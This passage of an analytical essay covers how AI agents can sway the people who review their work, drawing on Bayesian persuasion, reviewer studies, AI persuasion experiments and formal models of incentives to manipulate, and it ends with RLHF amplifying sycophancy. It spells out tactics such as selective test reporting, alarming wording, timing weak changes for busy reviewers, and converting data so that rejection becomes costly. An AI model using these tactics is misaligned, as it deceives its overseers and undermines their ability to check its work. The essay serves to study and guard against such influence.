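and approves it. The reviewer now approves 60 changes out of 100, and half of them are unsound. The gains and losses cancel, so the review is worth no more than rejecting everything unread.

| What the agent reports | Approvals per 100 changes | Unsound changes approved | Value of review per change |
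| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which changes are sound | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Good" for every sound change and 3/7 of the unsound ones | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| "Good" for every change, to a reviewer who takes this at face value | 100 | 70 | -0.4 |

The agent can't get a rational reviewer to approve more than 60 of the 100 changes. If more than 3/7 of the unsound changes passed, a flagged change would have less than a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the reviewer would reject every flagged change. In general, if a share $p$ of changes is sound and the reviewer approves any change whose probability of being sound is at least $t$, with $t$ larger than $p$, the agent can win approval for at most $p/t$ of them. Correct reasoning doesn't prevent the agent from winning these approvals, because it only requires the reviewer's beliefs to average out to the original 30 per cent. They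 do here, since the reviewer is 50 per cent confident that each of the 60 changes is sound and certain that the other 40 are unsound.

The reviewer also never rejects a sound change under this rule, so no colleague will complain that good work is being held up. A stricter threshold would help. A reviewer who required a 90 per cent chance of soundness would approve at most 33 changes in 100, about 3 of them unsound, and would keep a value of about 0.27 per change. But this reviewer would have to reject changes that looked worth approving, such as one with a 60 per cent chance of being sound.

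### What the result assumes

The main assumption is commitment, which means that the agent fixes its reporting rule in advance, the reviewer knows the rule, and the agent then reports each result truthfully. An agent that could choose its words after seeing each result would call every change good. A rational reviewer would expect this, ignore the reports and reject every change. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication, so 60 per cent is an upper limit for a rational reviewer with these starting beliefs. They also show that the assumption can be weakened. If the reviewer knows which tests the agent ran and can verify whatever it shows, the possible outcomes are the same even when the agent may withhold results.

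Some institutions come close to commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. In code review, the nearest equivalent is a fixed set of tests that the reviewer can inspect. A description that the agent writes afresh for each change is further from commitment. However, a trained model that describes thousands of changes in much the same way is in effect following a rule, and a reviewer could estimate that rule by counting how many of the changes it called "good" later failed.

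The example also assumes that the agent controls everything the reviewer learns, that both start from the same probabilities, and that the agent cares only about approvals. The first assumption fails if the reviewer reads some of the flagged code. A reviewer who is wrong about the rule can do worse than the model's limit, as the table's last row illustrates.

### Framing, order and attention

The way a review tool presents code affects what reviewers find. Most tools list files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes that await review) from 138 open-source projects and found that files shown earlier received more comments. In an experiment for the same paper, 106 developers reviewed a five-file change with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last, and some participants saw those two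 files swapped. The odds of finding one bug, an unhandled boundary case, were 64 per cent lower when its file came last, so a reviewer with an even chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 26 per cent chance in the last. Position had no effect on the other bug. Renaming the files was enough to swap them, so an agent that names files also sets the reading order, whether or not anyone intends it to.

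An AI can also direct people's attention, even when they check its comments carefully. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 professional developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. Those who began with a review written by ChatGPT kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised and mostly focused on the parts of the code it had commented on, while developers who worked unaided commented on widely varying parts. Those with ChatGPT's review found more minor issues, but not a larger number of serious ones. They didn't accept its comments blindly. Even developers who received a list of every planted flaw took as long as unaided reviewers, because they checked each comment against the code.

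The evidence on framing is weaker. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that how agents describe their pull requests is associated with how reviewers respond, but better-organised descriptions may just come with simpler or better changes. An experiment can separate the effect of framing from that of the code itself. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) labelled some human-written code as written by a language model and tracked reviewers' eyes as they read. The label made reviewers spend longer on the code without examining it more thoroughly.

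Explanations seem to increase trust more reliably than they improve judgement. In an online experiment with 34 participants, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers placed more trust in a review tool that explained itself more fully. All the tool's recommendations were meant to be followed, so the experiment couldn't test whether the explanations helped anyone catch a bad one. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on both correct and incorrect assertions, which are lines that state what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74 per cent accuracy and incorrect ones with 49 per cent, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

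### Timing, defaults and closed-off options

An agent also influences a reviewer by when and how often it asks for approval. The reviewer may stop reading the requests if they come at every step, or face a change too large to check if the agent asks only at the end. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that would pass review, so the most convenient schedule may not catch the most errors.

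The builders of an AI tool can also use a model of its user to decide whether the tool should ask for approval at all. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, found that the suggestions developers accepted tended to follow longer intervals and to go to people who had accepted more in the past. They used such features to build a system that predicts acceptance before a suggestion appears, so that a tool can withhold suggestions the developer would probably reject. This reduces interruptions, but it would also raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions, and developers would see fewer suggestions they disagree with.

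A default determines what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the team lets a change go live after 24 hours unless somebody objects, what Baum and Laux call a gate becomes a switch, and a busy reviewer's silence counts as approval even though the reviewer's beliefs haven't changed.

The agent can also make rejection a worse option before it asks for approval. For example, it might convert the shop's customer records to a new format and then ask whether to keep the new checkout page that uses them. The reviewer can still say no, but restoring the old format would take three days. In the Boltzmann model, approval depends on $d = U_{\text{approve}} - U_{\text{reject}}$. A persuasive description raises $U_{\text{approve}}$, while the conversion lowers $U_{\text{reject}}$. With $\beta = 1$, lowering $U_{\text{reject}}$ by 2 raises an undecided reviewer's chance of approving from 50 to 88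 per cent. The reviewer's beliefs may already be accurate, so better information wouldn't help. The agent would have to ask before converting the records.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that when an AI ranks and formats the options for a major life decision, such as choosing a career, it affects which futures seem realistic before the person chooses. On this view, someone can have many options and still have little real say. The argument is conceptual, and Ji doesn't measure how often this happens.

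### Agents that learned to influence a partner

The planner built by Sadigh and colleagues influenced drivers using an explicit model of what the drivers wanted. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead used only recordings of people playing together in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on stored data such as these recordings, without trial and error on live partners.

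In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the partner, who in one game dropped an onion to serve the soup. The recordings used for training contained no example of this tactic, but they did show some players putting plates down and others picking up nearby plates, and training combined these two behaviors.

In another task, tomato soup was worth double and the agent had to steer its partner away from onions. It blocked the way when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions and returned to its own work once the partner went for tomatoes. It estimated the partner's current strategy using a human model, which it had learned by predicting what would happen next in the game. This time the recordings included players who knew about the bonus and so had a reason to try to influence their partners.

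The researchers also paired each agent with a scripted partner that always chose onions. All the agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the better scores with people came from changes in what the people did. Only ten people took part in the tests, and the game is much simpler than most work. But the same kind of training could in principle use a coding agent's log of proposals and verdicts, since the log also records how a person responds. Hong and colleagues warn that such influence helps people only if the agent has the right objective, and they cite recommender systems as a case where it did not.

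### How strong AI persuasion is

The largest measurements of persuasion come from politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved ratings about 14 points towards the position they argued for. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. After about eight hours with a tool that let them study the AI's methods, debaters moved ratings 9.7 points.

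The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

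In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues no longer detected an effect on a new donation. Other experiments have also found that AI can be highly persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

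All of these participants had agreed to a conversation on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an assistant they had built, which did not try to persuade anyone for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

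Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. One reason is that the covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the topic. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because users whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their views no more than others did. When the covert assistant brought up basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

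Neither set of experiments tested an AI that plans its influence over several steps. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested this in a simulation where the users were language models playing characters, and the assistants were instructed to lead them towards choices that contradicted the users' goals. When the assistant made a single recommendation, users accepted it in 2.1 per cent of cases if the assistant had not planned ahead and 14.7 per cent if it had. With one more exchange, the rates were 5.6 and 35.8 per cent. An automated detector also rated the planned messages as less manipulative. However, Ye and colleagues found that effect sizes estimated from simulated people are often badly wrong, so these results are a reason to test planning with real people but can't be used to estimate how much it would matter.

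### Trust and habit over time

Repeated contact with an AI can change a reviewer's attitude toward it as well as their decisions. In the four weeks before the covert persuasion began, average trust in the assistant built by Velez and colleagues rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Higher trust may be justified if the assistant works well, but it becomes a problem for oversight if the reviewer checks less and the quality of the work later falls.

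In a survey of 116 developers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that 25 per cent reported reading every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs, with a correlation of 0.66. The survey asked people about their own habits at one point in time, so it can't establish that trust had reduced their checking or that less checking caused the bugs. More experienced developers said they read more carefully, which is some evidence that not everyone becomes careless.

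Evidence of slow change in what reviewers want is harder to find. A reviewer who reads one agent's code every day for a year might come to prefer its style and see other solutions as mistakes. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the reviewer's standards before and after that year and compare the change with that of similar reviewers who hadn't used the agent.

### From voters to code reviewers

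Political experiments show that text from an AI can change what people say and do within minutes, and that false claims can work about as well as true ones. They don't measure the size of this effect in code review, where a reviewer can run the code, may have to answer for the result, and will often find out later whether a change was sound. Few voters can test a policy this way. Knowledge may offer some protection, but the evidence is slight. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Kaufman's programmers had relevant skills but still did no better than chance on incorrect assertions.

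In other ways reviewers are more exposed than voters. The covert political assistant had to wait for a chance to raise its subject, whereas everything a coding agent writes to its reviewer bears on a decision the reviewer is about to make. An approval also takes effect at once, so persuasion can influence it even if the effect fades within months. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to the reviewer's situation. They paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that, for some of them, presented it positively. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and 0.10 remained after three weeks. Slanting a discussion that the person has to have anyway may therefore work much better than waiting for a chance to raise a subject.

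*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) are surveys in which reviewers compared pull requests written by people and by AI. Neither attributes the differences to AI authorship. Both always asked about human work first, so the order of the questions may have influenced the answers. A direct test of how an agent's descriptions affect approval would give professional reviewers a mixture of sound and unsound changes, randomly vary how the agent describes them, and count how many unsound changes the reviewers approve.

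## Influence, manipulation and the incentive to influence

Experiments can show that an AI's wording changes what people approve, but they don't show whether training rewarded that wording or whether it is manipulation. Those are separate claims, and defining them requires a model in which the person can change.

### A person whose standards can change

Developers usually describe the training of an agent as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, the number of future steps that count. The reward function is fixed, so when a code reviewer provides the scores, this description holds only if the reviewer's standards stay the same.

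Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person could be in. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A single rule governs how the world and the person change:

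$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next world state $s_{t+1}$ and cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current states and the AI's action $a_t$. It combines the rules $f^{s}$ and $f^{H}$ from the three equations. Here $\theta$ is the part of $z^{H}$ that affects evaluation. In this model, the person only scores what happens.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. If $\xi^{\theta} = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through over a horizon of $H$ steps, the definitions are:

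- The natural evolution is the probability distribution $P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, which describes how the person would change if the AI did nothing.
- A policy $\pi$ influences the person if $P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$.
- An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Influence in this sense can be good or bad, and any difference in probabilities counts, however small. If 30 per cent of reviewers would become careless within a year anyway, and 50 per cent do when they work with the agent, the agent influences reviewers, even though nobody can tell which of the careless ones it affected. Under the third definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person only if every optimal policy influences them. If only some optimal policies do, there is no incentive,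 but training might still produce one of those policies.

The model leaves open whether a new belief counts as a change in $\theta$. A reviewer who learns that a change contains a bug will score it lower, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that the reviewer's reward function has changed. They would prefer to model beliefs separately. In practice, methods that learn a reward function from people's feedback mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases, so a measured change in $\theta$ could come from any of them.

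### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing changes him back. Bob initially scores a step with conspiracy theories at -100, but scores it at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. The appendix has an example with a different story that the paper describes as mathematically identical. In that example, inaction is worth +10 to the person in the original state and -100 to the person in the changed state.

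Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each moment, according to his cognitive state at the time:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Influencing Bob at every step earns -100 at the first step and +100 at each later step. Over two steps, influence earns a total of 0 and inaction earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30, so the best policy makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. If inaction were worth 0 to the original Bob, the two-step totals would tie, and influence would still earn more over three or more steps.

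A stronger objection from Bob would only lengthen the horizon at which influence starts to score higher. If his first score were -1,000, that horizon would be 13 steps. To prevent influence at every horizon, Bob would have to object more strongly as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two would never settle.

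The table gives the three-step totals according to who does the scoring.

| Who scores all three steps | Always do nothing | Always influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | -300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | -300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 30 | 100 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, because each also judges what the system should do while he is in the other state. The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

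Bob may end up more satisfied by his own account, but that justifies the sum only if scores from different cognitive states are on the same scale and can be added. In another example from the paper, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state. In the other state, the same person is more generous and scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states, but influencing them first and then doing nothing earns 25 over two steps, while doing nothing throughout earns 10. An agent could similarly gain by making a reviewer more generous with scores in general, even if the reviewer never came to like anything the agent did to achieve it.

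The payoffs also don't determine whether to trust the original Bob or the changed one. An appendix example uses the same payoffs, but here an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired and is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the changed Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, so someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate. They compare eight objectives that make this judgement in different ways.

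### How the horizon matters

A longer horizon makes more influence possible, because a system can't learn a plan that takes more steps than its training covers. It also makes more influence worthwhile. Suppose a coding agent gets more reward for larger approved changes and averages 0.7 per submission. It could instead begin with five tiny, flawless changes that earn 0.2 each but win the reviewer's lasting trust, and then earn 0.9 per submission. The agent would give up 2.5 over the first five submissions and gain 0.2 on each later one, so building trust first earns more if the horizon is at least 18 submissions.

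Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for moment-by-moment reward. It applies under these conditions:

1. The model is finite, the person has exactly two possible cognitive states, and every action has a certain outcome.
2. The person moves from the first cognitive state to the second only if the AI takes a particular influence action, which it is able to reach.
3. The person can never move back.
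4. Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the influence than any policy can earn without it.

When these conditions hold and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences the person. The proof relies on the fact that a policy gives up a fixed amount of reward to reach the influence action, while the advantage afterwards grows with every step. The trust example meets the conditions if five tiny changes always win the reviewer's trust and nothing ever destroys it. Real reviewers can lose trust after one bad release, which limits how far the theorem applies to them. Bob's case doesn't meet the third condition, because inaction changes him back, so his result has to come from direct calculation.

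A shorter horizon is not always safer, because it can leave out the delayed harms of influence. Suppose a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but it makes users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that optimizes only the next reward serves clickbait to any user who isn't disillusioned yet, while a system with a longer horizon serves news because it accounts for the later drop in reward. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

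Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could make it optimal to encourage addiction, because one recommendation can't get a user addicted but a long series might. The incentive to influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of the paper's examples, influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 at every step. Influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

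The true horizon can also be longer than it looks. Some recommenders choose one video at a time by predicting which will lead to the longest viewing session. Developers then retrain the predictor on data from the deployed system. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle is equivalent to reinforcement learning over the whole session. A team that selected each version of a coding agent by how many customers still used it after a month could therefore create incentives that span a month, even if the agent never planned beyond the next submission.

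### Incentives in a causal diagram

In all these examples, the system earns more because it changes the person. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a tool for finding such cases, the causal influence diagram. It has decision nodes for the AI's choices, structure nodes for relevant facts about the world, and utility nodes for what training optimises. Arrows run from causes to effects. For an agent whose reward is approval, part of the diagram is

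$$\text{description} \longrightarrow \text{reviewer's opinion} \longrightarrow \text{approval}$$

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can affect its utility through that variable. In the diagram, this means a path runs from a decision through the variable to a utility node. Here the path runs through the reviewer's opinion, so the agent has an incentive to control that opinion.

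Now suppose the agent is rewarded only when its code passes a hidden set of tests. The description still affects the reviewer's opinion, but the opinion no longer affects the reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence the reviewer. The incentive returns if the developers run the tests only on approved changes, because the agent then needs approval to earn any reward. This arrow from approval to reward is easy to leave out, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that the right nodes and arrows for a given training setup are often ambiguous.

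A diagram can also show the effect of the horizon. A recommender's choice today affects the user's state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's reward. If the system maximises the sum of rewards, a path runs from today's choice through the user's future state to utility, but that path is missing if each choice counts only towards its own immediate reward. However, the diagram doesn't show how strong an effect is. An agent that can barely change anyone's mind would gain almost nothing by trying, even if all the arrows are there.

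The incentive to influence defined by Carroll, Foote and colleagues differs from an instrumental control incentive because it also includes side effects. Suppose the agent rewarded by hidden tests earns most by making enormous changes, and these wear the reviewer out until they stop reading. Every optimal policy then influences the reviewer, so the agent has an incentive to influence, but it has no instrumental control incentive because it gains nothing from the reviewer's carelessness. The reverse can happen in the clickbait example if serving ordinary news counts as doing nothing. A far-sighted recommender serves news because the user's trust is valuable to it, so it has an instrumental control incentive over that trust. But its best policy has the same effect on the user as doing nothing, so it has no incentive to influence.

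Removing only the causal path therefore isn't enough to protect a reviewer from side effects. But the broader definition doesn't show whether the system gains from the change in the person, which matters for predicting what it would do if the person resisted.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

A system with an incentive to influence people may never act on it, because training is too short or the data too limited for it to discover the rewarding behaviour, or because it settles on a policy that is good but not the best. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also describe systems that influence people without any incentive in their objective. Language models learn from text that includes manipulative dialogue, and can imitate it even if nothing rewards them for its effect on the reader. The researchers therefore argue that an assessment of incentives should cover the whole training setup, including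 the data.

An incentive is a reason to expect that enough training will produce a behaviour, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it does. Similarly, evidence of influence isn't enough to establish an incentive. For example, reviewers might approve more of an agent's changes when its descriptions are longer, even if training didn't reward long descriptions.

### The four axes of manipulation

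Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they vary along four axes.

- **Incentive:** the behaviour would increase the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
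- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness, but it is hard to measure. Under one proposed test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Applying this test requires knowing what the system predicts, which is hard to determine for a language model. Another approach is to change how actions affect the world and see whether the system adapts. For example, a team could replace a reviewer who likes long descriptions with one who likes short ones. If the agent learns to write shorter descriptions and keeps its approval rate, that is some evidence that it chooses descriptions for their effect on the reviewer.

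Covertness is also difficult to measure. If researchers ask people whether an AI tried to change their minds, the question may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which outcome is better.

The axes can give different answers in the same case.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
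| A tutoring system orders exercises to raise test scores | Yes | Yes, if it plans the order | Low, since students expect to learn | Usually none |
| A coding agent words a warning to alarm the reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer's reaction earns reward | Yes, if it chose the words for that reaction | Partial, since the tone is obvious but its effect may not be | Depends on how real the danger is |
| A coding agent's true summary leaves out the failed tests | Yes, if approval earns reward | Depends on why it left them out | High | Likely, if the change is faulty |
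| During random exploration, an agent submits a bad change when the reviewer is too busy to read it | Yes, if approval earns reward | No | High | Yes, if the change causes damage |

Incentive and intent aren't enough to make influence manipulative. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a system for teaching mathematics would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and that people can consent to this kind of influence.

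It is less clear whether the alarming warning is manipulative. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, but they don't seem clearly manipulative. If the agent writes "this could destroy every customer record" about a change with a one in ten chance of doing so, the alarm helps the reviewer take a real risk seriously. If the agent estimates the chance at one in a million, the same sentence is still true but is likely to mislead the reviewer.

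The selective summary might also be deceptive. On most accounts, deception requires intending to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. Someone can keep a friend from boarding a plane by telling true stories about recent crashes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation doesn't have to create false beliefs.

But selection can be open. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, the reviewer knows exactly how the agent chooses its tests. The reviewer does no worse than with an agent that reports nothing, but worse than with one that reveals which changes are sound, so whether the selection harms the reviewer depends on which of these agents it is compared with.

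### Are intent and harm necessary?

The accident in the table's last row is the main argument for requiring intent. A definition without intent would count a single random submission as manipulation, because the submission was rewarded, covert and harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider such a definition too broad, but they also recognize that requiring intent is difficult because nobody agrees on how to measure it or how much of it is enough. Among philosophers, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, while Baron argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. In financial law, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

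Training makes this distinction harder to draw. Suppose the accidental submission earns a reward, and after thousands of similar rewards the agent regularly submits its weakest changes at busy times. The timing is no longer random, but the agent may have learned only a habit, without predicting what the reviewer will do. The habit would count as manipulation if the definition requires only a systematic pattern that serves an objective, but not if it requires explicit planning.

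The argument against including harm in the definition of manipulation is that some apparently manipulative influence does good. When a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some might call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm, in which case almost all manipulation would meet the harm condition. Kenton and colleagues define harm in terms of bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states, and acknowledge that their definition of manipulation may therefore include a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

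Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. This leaves little room for pressure, which some philosophers count as a form of manipulation. An agent that resubmits a rejected change twenty times hides nothing, and the reviewer can still reasonably reject it again. If the reviewer gives in, neither "persuasion" nor "coercion" seems quite right. The agent that converts the customer records before asking for approval is closer to coercion, because it influences the reviewer by making refusal worse, without impairing their reasoning.

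The choice of definition matters less for oversight than it does in law. A faulty change that goes live breaks the shop whether the agent planned to get approval or got it by accident. Developers can therefore measure influence first, then use the four axes to decide what to do about it. They can look for an incentive before deployment, and reviewers can resist influence more easily when it is less covert. Intent affects what the agent is likely to do next, since a system that plans for approval may find another way to get it if the first is blocked.

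### What counts as doing nothing

The definitions of influence and of the incentive to influence both depend on the inaction policy. That policy is easy to imagine for a recommender that Bob could stop using, but much harder to imagine for an agent that its overseer relies on.

Suppose the coding agent also monitors the shop and reports 95 per cent of serious faults, with no false alarms. On any given day there is a 10 per cent chance of such a fault. If the agent reports nothing, the reviewer should conclude that the chance of a fault is

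$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.006$$

So the agent's silence lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the inaction policy is to stay silent, the definition counts honestly reporting faults as influence, but not starting to hide them. It still works mathematically, but it no longer distinguishes an agent that leaves the reviewer's judgement alone from one that misleads the reviewer.

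Other baselines give different results. Comparing the reviewer with a similar person who never had the agent would include all the effects of depending on it, such as skills lost through lack of practice, but after two years such a person may be hard to find. Another baseline could be switching the agent off and telling the reviewer, so that they no longer take its silence as a sign that all is well. A third could be a standard report that lists every test result in a fixed order. This last option suits code review best because the agent has to submit some description anyway, though whoever chooses the format is also deciding what the reviewer should notice.

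Researchers who study recommenders face a similar choice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, which they call a somewhat arbitrary choice. The way a person would change without an AI also isn't necessarily good for them. For example, a reviewer might become careless on their own, and an agent that kept them alert would count as influencing them.

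Carroll, Foote and colleagues still consider the inaction policy useful for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution where influence is especially hard to define. When a reviewer depends on an agent, developers should therefore choose the baseline before they measure the agent's influence, and check whether a different reasonable baseline would reverse the result.

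## What happens when an AI is trained on human approval

A reward that depends on a person's approval can give an AI an incentive to influence that person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, uses such a reward. In its usual form it works like this:

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person reads them and picks the better one.
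3. Developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r$, to predict these choices. It usually assumes that the person prefers response A to response B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, which is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
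5. People judge the new model's responses, and developers may repeat the cycle.

This loop works through the person's state of mind. In a post on causal models of training, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people read a response before they rate it, so the response can affect how they rate it. Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent this influence, because it can occur even if the AI gives only one response. Carroll and colleagues argue that many variants of RLHF most resemble objectives that reward undesirable influence.

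Comparing finished work can also penalize an agent for finding bugs. Suppose the coding agent does the same job twice and writes the same code both times. In session A it also writes an extra test, which fails, and reports the failure. In session B it never writes that test. Session A is more useful, because the reviewer can fix the bug. But a reviewer who sees no sign of trouble in B might value the result of B at 2 and the result of A at -1. With $\beta = 1$, this reviewer prefers B about 95 per cent of the time, and after enough such comparisons the reward model scores B 3 points higher. Training then makes the agent less likely to look for bugs, although it said nothing false in either session. The reviewer's choice depends on what they believe at the end, so training also rewards whatever the agent did earlier to produce that belief.

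### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a flaw in the reward changes the model. If the original model writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the ideal result of step 4 writes it with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its responses, and agreeing responses score 1 point more than correcting ones. At $\lambda = 1$ the trained model agrees 40 per cent of the time, and at $\lambda = 2$ it agrees 65 per cent of the time. If correcting responses scored 1 point more instead, training at $\lambda = 1$ would reduce agreement to 8 per cent. Training therefore amplifies whichever tendency the reward favours, and Shapira and colleagues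 trace a reward that favours agreement back to bias in people's comparisons.

The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false belief. If it did so only once in a thousand responses, the same reward at $\lambda = 2$ would leave agreement below 1 per cent.

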